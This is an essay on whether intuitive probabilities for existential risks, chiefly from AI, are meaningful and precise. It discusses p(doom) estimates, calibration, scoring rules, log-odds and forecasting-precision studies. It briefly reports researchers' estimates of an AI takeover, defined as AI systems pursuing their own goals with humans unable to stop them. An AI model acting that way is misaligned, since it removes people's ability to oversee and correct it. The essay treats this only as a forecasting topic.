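# Are precise probabilities for existential risks justified without a formal model?

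## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence are the usual candidates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes existential risks from catastrophic ones, which may affect around a tenth of the world's population but from which humanity could recover.

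People who work on existential risks often assign them probabilities. For asteroids, the probability can come from a formal derivation, meaning a calculation from observed frequencies or from an explicit model with stated inputs. Astronomers count the large objects that cross Earth's orbit and calculate how often one should hit. There is no comparable count for artificial intelligence, and most of the figures in circulation are intuitive estimates, meaning that someone weighed the evidence in their head and chose a number. The dispute is about whether trained judgement can support such a number, and how precise the number can be. Telling 1% from 0.01% is much harder than telling 30% from 3%, and much of the argument depends on whether judgement can do it.

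### Two statements from 2026

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. He was backing a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned with a post accusing the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported the figure as Hubinger's personal estimate and added that he judged the risk from current models to be low. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, and "p(doom)", insiders' shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, became a question for lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people.

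Two months later Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of the standard method for training chatbots on human ratings, told an audience in Toronto that there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quoted the phrase but left out his accompanying remarks on numbers, which are in the transcript. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and being in control, with humans unable to stop them. He then said that nobody has a quantitative model of this event, or a set of similar past cases, that would show whether its probability is 10% or 50%, so any number is somebody's subjective opinion.

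Christiano, like Hubinger, gives numbers. In the same lecture he said that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would make a takeover "something like a coin flip". In September, in a *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026), he had put the overall risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said he gave these figures to state his beliefs and convey roughly how big the problem is, and that he had no model that yields precise or stable estimates.

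The September figures show how the risk changes from year to year, which the word "high" does not. A steady 4% a year would add up to about 11.5% over three years (1 − 0.96³), so a total of 15% implies a higher risk in the second and third years than in the first, nearly 6% each if the two are equal. The word is also vague enough that a listener in Toronto could have taken it to mean 15%, 50% or 90%, and Christiano may have raised his estimate since September.

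Hubinger's and Christiano's figures both concern existential risks, but they can't be compared directly because the events and deadlines differ. Hubinger was talking about extinction within ten years. Christiano was talking about loss of control, which some or most people might survive, within three years.

### Probability as frequency and as degree of belief

On one reading, a probability is the share of cases in which something happens over a long run of similar trials. In his Astral Codex Ten essay *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes an urn that holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones. The probability of drawing white is 40%, and anyone can check this by drawing a hundred balls and counting. Insurers estimate the probability of a house fire in much the same way.

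The method needs a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how often a kind of event happens. Human extinction has no past cases, since nobody would be alive to record one. Analysts can use other species, fallen empires, or earlier technologies as substitutes, but these give very different rates, and the analyst has to choose among them. A strict frequentist concludes that the phrase "the probability of human extinction by 2036" does not refer to anything, which is a stronger objection than that the probability is unknown.

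On the other reading, a probability measures how strongly a person expects something, given what they know. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, in *Truth and Probability* (written in 1926), and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in work of the 1930s, used bets to show that this strength can be measured. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow. A person's probability of rain is the price, in dollars, at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. If that price is 20 cents, their probability is 0.2 and their odds are 1 to 4.

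Bets can also show that a person's beliefs are inconsistent. Suppose the same person values the rain ticket and a matching no-rain ticket at 60 cents each. A bookmaker can sell that person both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay out $1, so the buyer loses 20 cents whatever the weather. De Finetti showed that prices avoid sure losses of this kind only if they obey the rules of probability. Philosophers call beliefs coherent if the prices based on them avoid such losses.

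Coherence constrains the probability of extinction very little, though. Someone who assigns 0.01 to extinction and 0.99 to survival is coherent, and so is someone who assigns 0.0001 and 0.9999. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit by betting against either of them at their own odds.

Extinction is also awkward to bet on, because nobody who bets that it will happen can collect. One way round this is to turn the bet into a loan. A sceptic gives a worrier $100 today, and the worrier repays a larger sum in ten years if humanity still exists. Ignoring interest, the break-even repayment is $100/(1 − p), where p is the probability of extinction. The repayment is $111.11 if p is 10%, $101.01 if p is 1%, and $100.01 if p is 0.01%. The last two differ by only a dollar, which a change of a tenth of a percentage point in the yearly interest rate would wipe out. The bet still defines the belief, but it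 is close to useless for inferring small probabilities from people's behaviour.

Comparing extinction with a known chance can reveal a person's degree of belief without a bet that pays out. For example, one can ask a person whether extinction this decade seems more or less likely than drawing a black ball from an urn of 10,000 balls, 100 of which are black, and then ask again with only one black ball in the urn. A person who can answer both questions has a degree of belief that is at least roughly numerical. Experiments would have to test whether people can answer the second question reliably.

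A degree of belief also doesn't show how much knowledge it is based on. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of two coins, one known to be fair and the other known to be biased, but not in which direction. Someone should assign a 50% probability to heads for either coin, but ten heads in a row should hardly change the estimate for the fair coin and should change the other a lot. Philosophers use the term "resilience" for how little an estimate would be expected to change with more evidence. Two people can both put the probability of extinction at 10% even though their estimates differ enormously in resilience.

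### How forecasters keep score

If probabilities are beliefs, some are still better than others, and forecasters can measure this. The two most important qualities are calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events they call 20% likely happen 20% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

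Neither quality guarantees the other. Imagine ten possible events, of which two happen, and three forecasters.

- Ana says 20% every time. Two events in ten happened, so her calibration is perfect, but she has told nobody which two to worry about.
- Ben says 50% for four events, including both that happened, and 0% for the other six. His calibration is perfect too (two out of four, none out of six), and his numbers separate the dangerous cases from the safe ones.
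- Cleo says 90% for the two events that happened and 60% for the eight that did not. She ranks every event correctly, so her discrimination is perfect, but eight things she called more likely than not failed to occur.

A scoring rule rolls both qualities into one figure. Write p for the stated probability, o for the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) and N for the number of forecasts. The Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the average squared miss:

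Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Zero is perfect and lower is better. The logarithmic score is the average logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Logarithmic score = (1/N) × Σ [o × ln p + (1 − o) × ln(1 − p)]

Here too zero is perfect, but the scores are negative, and numbers closer to zero are better.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | perfect | perfect | poor |
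| Discrimination | none | good | perfect |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Logarithmic score | −0.50 | −0.28 | −0.75 |

Ben wins on both scores, and Cleo's perfect ranking does not save her from coming last. (Ten forecasts are far too few to establish anyone's calibration in real life. If every event really had a 20% chance, exactly two out of ten would happen only about 30% of the time.)

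Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but announces p. Their expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The choice of p affects only the first term, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when forecasts are close to 0% or 100%, and existential risk estimates tend to be close to 0%. Ben said 0% six times. If one of those events had happened, his Brier score for that forecast would have been 1, the worst possible, but this would have been averaged over ten forecasts. His logarithmic score would have been infinitely bad, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and no later success could have repaired it.

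### The distance between 0.01 and 0.0001

Probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 differ by only 0.99 percentage points, but the first is 100 times the second. Which comparison matters depends on what the probability is for. Forecasters often use a third measure, the difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
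|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 0.0001 | 1 to 9,999 | −9.21 |

The gap between 0.01 and 0.0001 is about 4.6 units, practically the same as the gap between 0.01 and an even chance.

The log-odds scale is useful because it shows how much evidence a change in probability requires. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, new evidence multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, which is how likely the evidence is if the event is coming divided by how likely it is if the event is not. On the log-odds scale, this multiplication becomes addition. Moving someone from 0.01% to 1% takes evidence about 101 times likelier if the event is coming than if it is not, and moving them from 1% to 50% takes evidence 99 times likelier. So a person who says 1% when the evidence supports 0.01% has made about as large an error, in units of evidence, as a person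 who says 50% when it supports 1%. Almost everyone would notice the error of saying 50% instead of 1%, but saying 1% instead of 0.01% looks like rounding.

The gap between forecasts of 0.01 and 0.0001 affects the logarithmic score much more than the Brier score. If the event happens, the Brier scores are 0.9801 and 0.9998, both close to the worst possible, while the logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2. If the event does not happen, both forecasts score very well on either rule, and they differ by only about 0.0001 on the Brier score and 0.01 on the logarithmic score. A forecaster's good Brier score on ordinary questions may therefore be very little evidence for trusting one of these two forecasts from them over the other.

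### Meaning, information and policy

Arguments about p(doom) tend to run three questions together, and people who seem to disagree are often answering different ones.

One question is whether a probability for an existential risk means anything. A strict frequentist says it doesn't if the event has no reference class. On the degree-of-belief view, even the wildest guess has a meaning, as long as the guesser would stand by it when comparing the event with a random draw from an urn.

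Another question is whether the number carries information, meaning that it rises and falls with the actual danger. An estimate can be meaningful and still be noise, which is variation unrelated to any difference in the evidence or the event. Definitions cannot settle this question, which requires track records and experiments or, failing those, some reason to think that a person's judgement is informative on the subject. The science writer Philip Ball's complaint in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* is partly about this. Ball found remarkably little scrutiny of where Hubinger's and Coxon's claims came from, and a general assumption that the people who build the technology must know best. (Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, had called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable" on British television.) Ball thinks the framing matters more than the probabilities. But it is fair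 to ask where any intuitive estimate came from, and saying that the number expresses a sincere belief does not answer that.

Whether the number is good enough to act on in public policy depends on the decision. An estimate that can only separate "negligible" from "serious" may be enough to justify paying for research. It is too imprecise for a regulator whose rule takes effect at one chance in ten thousand, or for a cost-benefit analysis, where going from 0.0001 to 0.01 multiplies the expected loss by a hundred. Governments should also give reasons to people who do not share their hunches, and an intuitive judgement is hard for others to inspect.

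Christiano's position is consistent if the three are kept separate. He regards his estimates of 4% and 15% as meaningful statements of belief, but he does not claim that they are precise or stable. He still thinks the danger is large enough to call for immediate action. That view is defensible if the case for acting would hold even if the number were wrong by a factor of two or three. It would need a different defence if the number could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

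## Arguments for and against a number based on judgement alone

Christiano gives his 4% and 15% without a model, so anyone who wants to treat them as more than a record of what he believes has to defend the judgement that produced them. The usual defence has four premises:

1. Judgement draws on real evidence, even when nobody writes a model down.
2. Good forecasters' numbers are well calibrated on one-off events such as elections and wars.
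3. The exact number matters, so that replacing it with a nearby one makes the forecasts worse.
4. The skill that produces these numbers extends to existential questions.

If all four are true, a good forecaster's estimate of an existential risk is worth taking at face value, including its order of magnitude.

The premises about calibration and exact numbers are empirical, and researchers can test them on questions that resolve within months. Whether the skill extends to existential questions is also empirical, but nobody can test it directly because no forecaster has a track record on human extinction. The premise about evidence is partly a general point about reasoning, since people can weigh evidence without equations. It is also partly empirical, because the amount of evidence varies between questions. There may be plenty about next year's election and very little about a technology that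 doesn't exist yet.

### What a percentage adds to words

In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander imagines that the space agencies and SpaceX hire experts to judge whether people can land on Mars by 2050. The experts find that the planned rockets are fatally flawed and that better ones would take decades. Without building a mathematical model, they report that a landing is "very unlikely". Nobody would object to this. But reaching Pluto by 2050 is also very unlikely, and so is reaching the Andromeda galaxy, which would require overturning known physics. To distinguish these cases, the experts would need more phrases and an agreement about what each one meant, and a percentage would be clearer. An agency that would act differently at 5% and at 25% needs to know which one the experts mean.

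Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, makes the same point by citing an old survey in which 23 NATO officers disagreed about what probabilities such phrases express.

Percentages have a similar problem, because people can know what number someone believes and still disagree about whether it is high. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recall that experts were bewildered when Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

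The argument from clarity is a good reason to state a number, but it isn't evidence that the number is accurate. It also stops working for very low probabilities. Alexander compares a handful of verbal grades with the hundred options that whole percentages provide, but whole percentages can't express 0.01%. He uses a finer scale himself when he gives a probability of 0.001% to the idea that vaccines cause autism. Adding decimal places is easier than making judgements fine enough to justify them. Against the charge of false precision, Alexander cites studies in which the extra digit in superforecasters' numbers carried information.

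### The same number from different amounts of knowledge

Alexander adds a third case to the fair coin and the coin of unknown bias. In this case, the object could be a coin, a die, a roulette wheel or an American presidential election, and someone has sorted its outcomes into two bins and arbitrarily labelled one of them "heads". The probability of heads is again 50%. Alexander concludes that a probability describes the balance between outcomes and need not describe how much anyone knows about them. The word "no" works in the same way. It is the right answer when someone asks whether vaccines cause autism, which dozens of excellent studies have examined, and when someone asks whether drinking monkey blood does, which nobody has proposed. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the answer can ask.

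Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, podcasters who follow the philosopher Karl Popper, object in the notes to their episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* (2024) that it is insane for 50% to mean both "equally likely" and "I have no idea". In *Mill's Conversion*, Skyrms (2018) finds the same complaint in John Stuart Mill in 1843 and again in Popper, who called it the "paradox of ideal evidence" and believed that no theory of degrees of belief could solve it.

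But the theory can represent the difference between the coins, because people can have beliefs about a coin's bias as well as about the next toss. Suppose a person is sure that the fair coin's bias is 0.5, but spreads their belief about the other coin's bias evenly over every possible value from 0 to 1. Both beliefs give a 50% chance of heads on the first toss. After ten heads in a row, the estimate for the fair coin is still 50%, while the less resilient estimate for the other coin has risen to 11/12, or about 92%. So Masrani and Chugg are right that "50%" omits information, and Alexander is right that a second question can recover it, though only if someone is available to answer.

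 Alexander goes too far on one related claim. He says that someone with zero knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50%. The answer depends on how that person divides up the outcomes:

| Outcomes treated as equally likely | Number of outcomes | Probability of extinction by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction; no extinction | 2 | 50% |
| Extinction; collapse with survivors; neither | 3 | 33% |
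| Extinction in each year from 2027 to 2036; no extinction | 11 | 91% |

The person knows equally little in all three rows. The economist John Maynard Keynes, whose early work was on probability, illustrated the problem with a book whose colour we don't know. If our ignorance justifies giving "the book is red" a probability of 50%, it also justifies giving 50% to "black" and to "blue". But the book can be only one of these colours, so the three probabilities cannot add up to 150%.

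The 50% in Alexander's third case comes from the labels being arbitrary. Suppose the two bins have chances p and 1 − p, and the label "heads" is equally likely to be on either. The probability of heads is then ½p + ½(1 − p), which is ½ whatever p is. Extinction is not an arbitrary label for one of two bins, so no similar argument makes its probability 50%.

Alexander doesn't use the 50% himself because he argues that people know more than they think. They know that most technologies don't destroy the world and that the world has lasted for eons. They also have reason to think AI is more dangerous than a new way of cracking walnuts. These facts suggest a probability well below 50% and above the probability for the walnut cracker, but both 1% and 0.01% are in that range.

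In 1843 Mill insisted that only observed frequencies could justify a probability and mocked the idea that "our ignorance can be coined into science", but he later changed his mind. The astronomer John Herschel wrote to him in December 1845 with counterexamples, which Skyrms reprints. No card player has seen spades turn up as trumps exactly as often as hearts, yet every player believes the chances are equal. A million throws of one pair of dice are evidence about a second pair only if someone judges the two pairs to be alike.

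Other critics had already made Mill doubt his view, and he rewrote the chapter for the 1846 edition. The later text of *Of The Calculation Of Chances* defines a probability as the degree of expectation that a person's evidence warrants. Someone drawing from a box of black and white balls in unknown proportions should treat the colours as equally likely, and should bet two to one against white if the box also contains a third colour. But Mill added that, outside games of chance, he could think of no case in which anyone should be satisfied with an estimate based on so little evidence. He thought a slight improvement in the data was worth more than the most elaborate calculation.

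### What a good track record supports

Alexander's main evidence for calibration is a team called Samotsvety, whose members win forecasting contests and make money on prediction markets. Suppose a client asks whether Joe Biden will be impeached, and the team says 17%. Alexander argues that this number is special because the team's forecasts are well calibrated, markets and other strong forecasters would arrive at roughly the same figure, and it rises and falls with the news by amounts that most people find sensible. He adds that an oil trader who relied on the team's numbers would, over the years, do better than one who used random numbers or added five points to each. If a philosopher still refuses to call the number a probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way.

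If the correct probability is 17%, estimating 20% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0009, while estimating 38% worsens it by 0.044 and estimating 83% by 0.44. It is therefore much easier to show that a team's numbers are roughly right than exactly right.

Alexander puts the chance that AI destroys all humans before 2100 at 20% and asks readers to treat that number like any other probability. But extinction can happen only once, so forecasters can't show that they are calibrated on it, and traders can't profit by betting on it repeatedly. Observers can still check whether good forecasters agree with one another and respond sensibly to news. Agreement is poor, since estimates of the chance of extinction from AI differ by factors of a hundred or more.

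Small probabilities may be harder to judge than moderate ones when the forecaster has less evidence. Someone forecasting an impeachment knows who controls Congress and how impeachment works, and can use this knowledge to make fine distinctions, such as between 17% and 20%. A person with much less evidence may be unable to distinguish even 1% from 0.01%, although these are about 23 times as far apart on the log-odds scale. The larger gap therefore doesn't show that a forecaster who can make the first distinction can also make the second.

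Masrani makes a more basic objection to track records in a letter called *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*. In 2019 Alexander made 37 predictions with 80% confidence and got 31 right, and made 17 with 90% confidence and got 16 right. Masrani says we learn from this about Alexander's feelings of certainty and nothing about the future. We could have learned the same thing from a few hundred pub quiz questions, without waiting a year.

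In Tetlock's tournaments, superforecasters used current news to anticipate the next year's events better than chance and better than most other people. A quiz tests whether people know how much they know, but it doesn't test this ability. Once someone has shown it, their numbers are informative about the events, just as a tested thermometer's readings are about the temperature. Masrani's objection is much stronger for events unlike any that the forecaster has been tested on.

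### Past cases, theory and guesswork

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic. An inductive estimate comes from past cases, as when a car insurer looks at accidents among drivers in the same city, perhaps of the same age or with the same type of car. The answer might vary by 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for insurance. A deductive estimate comes from a theory. Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has deduced that the man is after a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Asteroid estimates combine both methods. Astronomers extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones, and use data from nuclear tests to help work out how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture.

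A subjective estimate comes from the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that judgement is an independent source of knowledge. They argue that the forecaster is either relying on past cases or theory, without having to explain how, or guessing.

For extinction from AI, they find neither. People have suggested extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. Theories that start from the computing power of the human brain make shaky assumptions and don't address loss of control at all. A good record in other fields doesn't help much either. If a forecaster famous for calling elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody should become more worried about aliens. (Narayanan and Kapoor also calculate that a track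 record would almost never expose a forecaster who exaggerates tiny risks.)

They do not object in principle to probabilities for unique events, and say they largely agree with Alexander about this. They object on empirical grounds that forecasts of this particular event are extremely unreliable and lack justification. They accept that this could change, and they see more promise in forecasts of AI milestones. Their position is close to the one Mill reached in 1846.

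Their argument is weakest where it treats an estimate based on a poor reference class as a mere guess. They concede that AI differs from other subjects only in degree. Tetlock's example is Greece's possible exit from the euro, which looked unprecedented in 2015 but was also a case of failed negotiation, of withdrawal from an international agreement and of forced currency conversion. If reference classes are better or worse by degree, then estimates based on them are more or less reliable by degree, and a weak analogy gives a bad measurement instead of none. An estimate that was wrong by a factor of three could still distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk. But defenders of intuitive estimates would have to show that the errors are that small, and they can't show this just by pointing out that the analogies have some value.

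Hickman's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor begins with nuclear war, which also lacks a good reference class. The nuclear policy expert James Acton compared forecasting it to predicting a present-day American election from the results before 1804, but still thought forecasting worthwhile. Part of its value is in conditional questions, such as how much a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea would raise the odds of nuclear use. Hickman adds that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too. They write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which raises the question of how much. They also call Khan's 15% about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist, which implies a threshold for that label of about 0.015%.

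Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, said there was no scientific basis for any calculable probability of a European war, or of the price of copper in twenty years' time. "We simply do not know," he wrote. People still have to act, and he thought they did so by convention: they assume the present is a good guide to the future, trust the opinions already reflected in prices, and copy the majority.

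One of Hickman's examples is a European war. On 11 December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Four days later the first hundred forecasters put the probability at 34%. The forecast rose to 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. A single success can't establish calibration, and the forecasters were looking only about a year ahead, but the example counts against refusing to put any number on a war.

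Keynes's remark about copying the majority is harder to dismiss. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that forecasters will start from the medians published after a 2022 tournament on existential risks and adjust them only slightly. The forecasters would then agree more and more without having learned anything. Mill argued similarly that a prejudice that misleads one juror will probably mislead most of the others, so adding jurors can make a wrong verdict more likely.

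Narayanan and Kapoor also object that repeating the tournament might produce different numbers. Hickman replies that forecasts ought to change over time, as those about Ukraine did. This is a good reply if the evidence has changed, but not if the numbers change because someone has reworded the question, a problem Narayanan and Kapoor also mention.

Alexander's last argument is that formal models don't remove the need for judgement. Most problems allow more than one model, and somebody has to decide how much to trust each. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, and observe that no model can calculate the probability that it is itself wrong. They conclude that any forecast that allows for this must be a guess, while Alexander concludes that there is nothing wrong with informal reasoning. Neither conclusion follows, because the amount of judgement differs so much between cases. Astronomers have to judge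 whether their asteroid model is sound, but thousands of observed impacts limit how much that judgement can change the estimate, whereas estimates of the risk from AI depend almost entirely on judgement.

### Numbers in place of arguments

Popper held that knowledge grows when people propose explanations and try to refute them. His followers, who call themselves critical rationalists, object that a number without an explanation gives nobody anything to refute. Masrani criticises the philosopher Toby Ord, who starts from the expert community's view that AI has roughly a one in two chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within the century. Masrani imagines replying that he is an expert too and puts the chance at 0.00001%. Neither side learns anything from this exchange. Masrani, who does research on Bayesian methods in machine learning, accepts probabilities constrained by data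 or simulations but objects to those that nothing constrains.

Alexander answers a similar complaint by saying that nobody offers such numbers as arguments. In his view, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 20% for an AI catastrophe tells people what a knowledgeable person believes, as does saying that climatologists believe in global warming, and people who want the reasons can read Bengio's papers. This describes the number fairly, but climatologists' beliefs are good evidence for outsiders largely because climatologists agree and have data to show. When experts disagree by orders of magnitude, outsiders have to examine the experts' reasons.

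Masrani also denies that decisions require probabilities. Alexander imagines a president who learns that a flying saucer is about to land and refuses to act without a model. A real president would alert the military rather than the banana plantations, which Alexander takes as a judgement that aliens are more likely to attack than to ask for bananas. On Masrani's account, the president thinks up options and discards those that don't survive criticism. The two accounts overlap, because anyone who dismisses the banana plan is judging that it probably won't help. But that judgement is only a comparison and requires no number. Keynes believed that people could often rank probabilities without measuring them, and sometimes could not even rank them, as when the barometer is high but the clouds are black. Rankings are enough for the president, but a government dividing a budget between asteroids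 and AI needs some idea of the magnitudes.

Masrani makes another Popperian argument, that forecasts fail whenever the outcome depends on future knowledge. Thomas Malthus, for example, predicted mass starvation without knowing what people would later learn about growing food. Masrani thinks this problem applies to superintelligent AI but not to comets or volcanoes. Ord's example of a lift with a frayed cable suggests a reply. Given what people knew last week, there was a risk, but it drops to zero once someone inspects the cable and finds it sound. A probability sums up present knowledge, and the prospect of learning more makes it less resilient but not meaningless.

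The critics also include Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is now best known for warning that AI could kill everyone. In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008), he accepts the laws of probability but advises people not to invent numbers to put into them, writing that "numbers should come from numbers." Baseball players catch a ball without calculating where it will probably land, and he suspects that gut feelings of uncertainty also work better when left as feelings.

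Yudkowsky was responding to a talk about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. The speaker gave at least a one in a thousand chance that the safety analysis contained a mistake and, if it did, at least a one in a thousand chance that the collider would destroy the world. Multiplied, these give a chance of at least one in a million. Yudkowsky would have accepted the worry without the figures. He suspected that the speaker would have given the same numbers whatever physicists had published, which would mean the figures did not depend on the evidence.

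Some readers replied that people are bad at multiplying probabilities by intuition, so it is better to estimate the two component probabilities and multiply them than to guess the result. Others said that any starting number will do if people quickly revise it when it conflicts with another estimate. Yudkowsky agrees that using numbers can expose inconsistencies but warns that it may not show how to fix them.

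An example of Hickman's shows an advantage and a limit of stating probabilities as numbers, though Hickman probably didn't intend it to. A sceptic puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million. The sceptic also sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. These figures are inconsistent. The probability that the attack happens and AI then destroys humanity is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total. Nobody would have noticed the inconsistency if the sceptic had said "tiny", "unlikely" and "more worried". But the arithmetic doesn't show which of the three figures to change.

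Yudkowsky found an inconsistency of this kind in his own beliefs about whether the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the world. He would have been much more alarmed by a lottery device with a one in a million chance of destroying the world than he was by the collider, which suggests that he put the collider's risk below one in a million. But he did not think he could make a million statements as certain as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once, which suggests a risk above one in a million. He left the conflict unresolved because he saw no reason to think that changing either answer would make his beliefs more accurate. The lottery comparison is essentially the urn test that gives a degree of belief its meaning, and at one in a million its result conflicted with that of another reasonable way of measuring the same belief.

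## How finely trained forecasters can tell probabilities apart

The defence of intuitive estimates works only if the exact number matters. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence work, doubted that small differences between probabilities mean much. He asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance apart from greater conviction, and answered that the analyst is relying on gut feeling. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) quote Lowenthal in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* and test his doubt. They made a very large set of old forecasts vaguer and checked whether the forecasts got worse.

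### The rounding test

The procedure is to score the forecasts against what happened, divide the scale from 0 to 100% into bins, replace each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and score them again.

Suppose we round forecasts to the midpoints of seven equal bins. The lowest bin runs from 0 to about 14%, so every forecast in it becomes 7.1%. A forecaster gives 100 events a 2% chance and another 100 a 12% chance, and 2 of the first group and 12 of the second happen. Rounding raises the average Brier score from 0.0626 to 0.0651, which is 4% worse, because it removes the forecaster's correct distinction between the two groups.

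If 7 events had happened in each hundred, the forecaster's distinction would have been noise, and rounding would have improved the score from 0.0676 to 0.0651. The test is worth running because the forecaster can fail it.

The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It won a series of tournaments that a research agency of the US intelligence community ran between 2011 and 2015. A typical question was whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions.

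The bins correspond to the ways intelligence analysts express uncertainty. "We assess that" implies only that a claim is probably true, which amounts to two bins. Low, moderate and high confidence make three. Official lists of phrases, from "remote" to "almost certain", make seven. An older list divided the scale equally, while the one in force since 2015 has narrow bins at the ends (up to 5% and from 95%) and wider ones elsewhere.

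Forecasts on the same question share an outcome, so the researchers did not treat them as independent evidence. They averaged each group's scores on each question, then calculated the percentage by which rounding raised that average. The table gives the mean of these percentages across questions, with the median in brackets. Higher figures mean that rounding reduced accuracy more.

| | Seven bins, narrow ends | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
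|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.7% (0.9%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained, in teams | 0.8% (0.9%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% (1.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Superforecasters, the 2% with the best scores each year, lost far more accuracy than other forecasters when their probabilities were rounded. So Lowenthal's doubt is wrong about them, at least if the alternative is a few verbal grades. Across all forecasters, rounding to seven equal bins caused only a small loss. The mean loss of 1.9% is not statistically significant, though the median loss is.

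The very large percentages in the bottom row arise partly because they are increases on scores close to zero. If everyone gives 1% to an event that does not happen, their average score is 0.0001. Rounding to 7.1% raises it to 0.0051, which is 51 times as high but still excellent. A few questions like this can greatly raise the mean, so the median of 10.2% is a better measure of how much rounding to seven equal bins worsens superforecasters' scores on an ordinary question.

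The two seven-bin columns suggest that much of the superforecasters' information was near the ends of the scale. With the same number of bins, narrowing the ones at the ends cuts their mean loss from 40.4% to 6.1%. When the researchers looked at each part of the scale separately, using equal bins, the superforecasters' loss from rounding was 1.8% around even odds, 7.0% between 29% and 42%, 16.2% between 15% and 28%, and 85.8% below that. The lowest bin is wide, so the 85.8% figure is weaker support for trusting small probabilities than it first appears.

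### Eleven bins, and the digit after that

Friedman and colleagues also asked how many bins each person could use. They rounded the person's forecasts into two bins, then three, and so on, until they could no longer detect a loss of accuracy. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 bins, with a standard deviation of 5.6. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015), an earlier draft with fewer forecasts, put the average for all participants at 3.8.

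These figures probably understate what people can do, because it takes many forecasts to detect a small loss of accuracy. People who answer more questions therefore tend to get a higher bin count, even if they are no better at forecasting. Skill also mattered. An hour of training in probability added about 0.65 of a bin, and working in a team added about half a bin, even after controlling for overall accuracy. Education and numeracy had no detectable effect.

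Forecasters used more distinct probabilities than the test could show they needed. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the average forecaster used 22 different probabilities in the tournament's second year and 30 in each of the next two. Still, most forecasts in the 2018 data were round numbers. About half were multiples of ten percentage points, and another quarter were other multiples of five.

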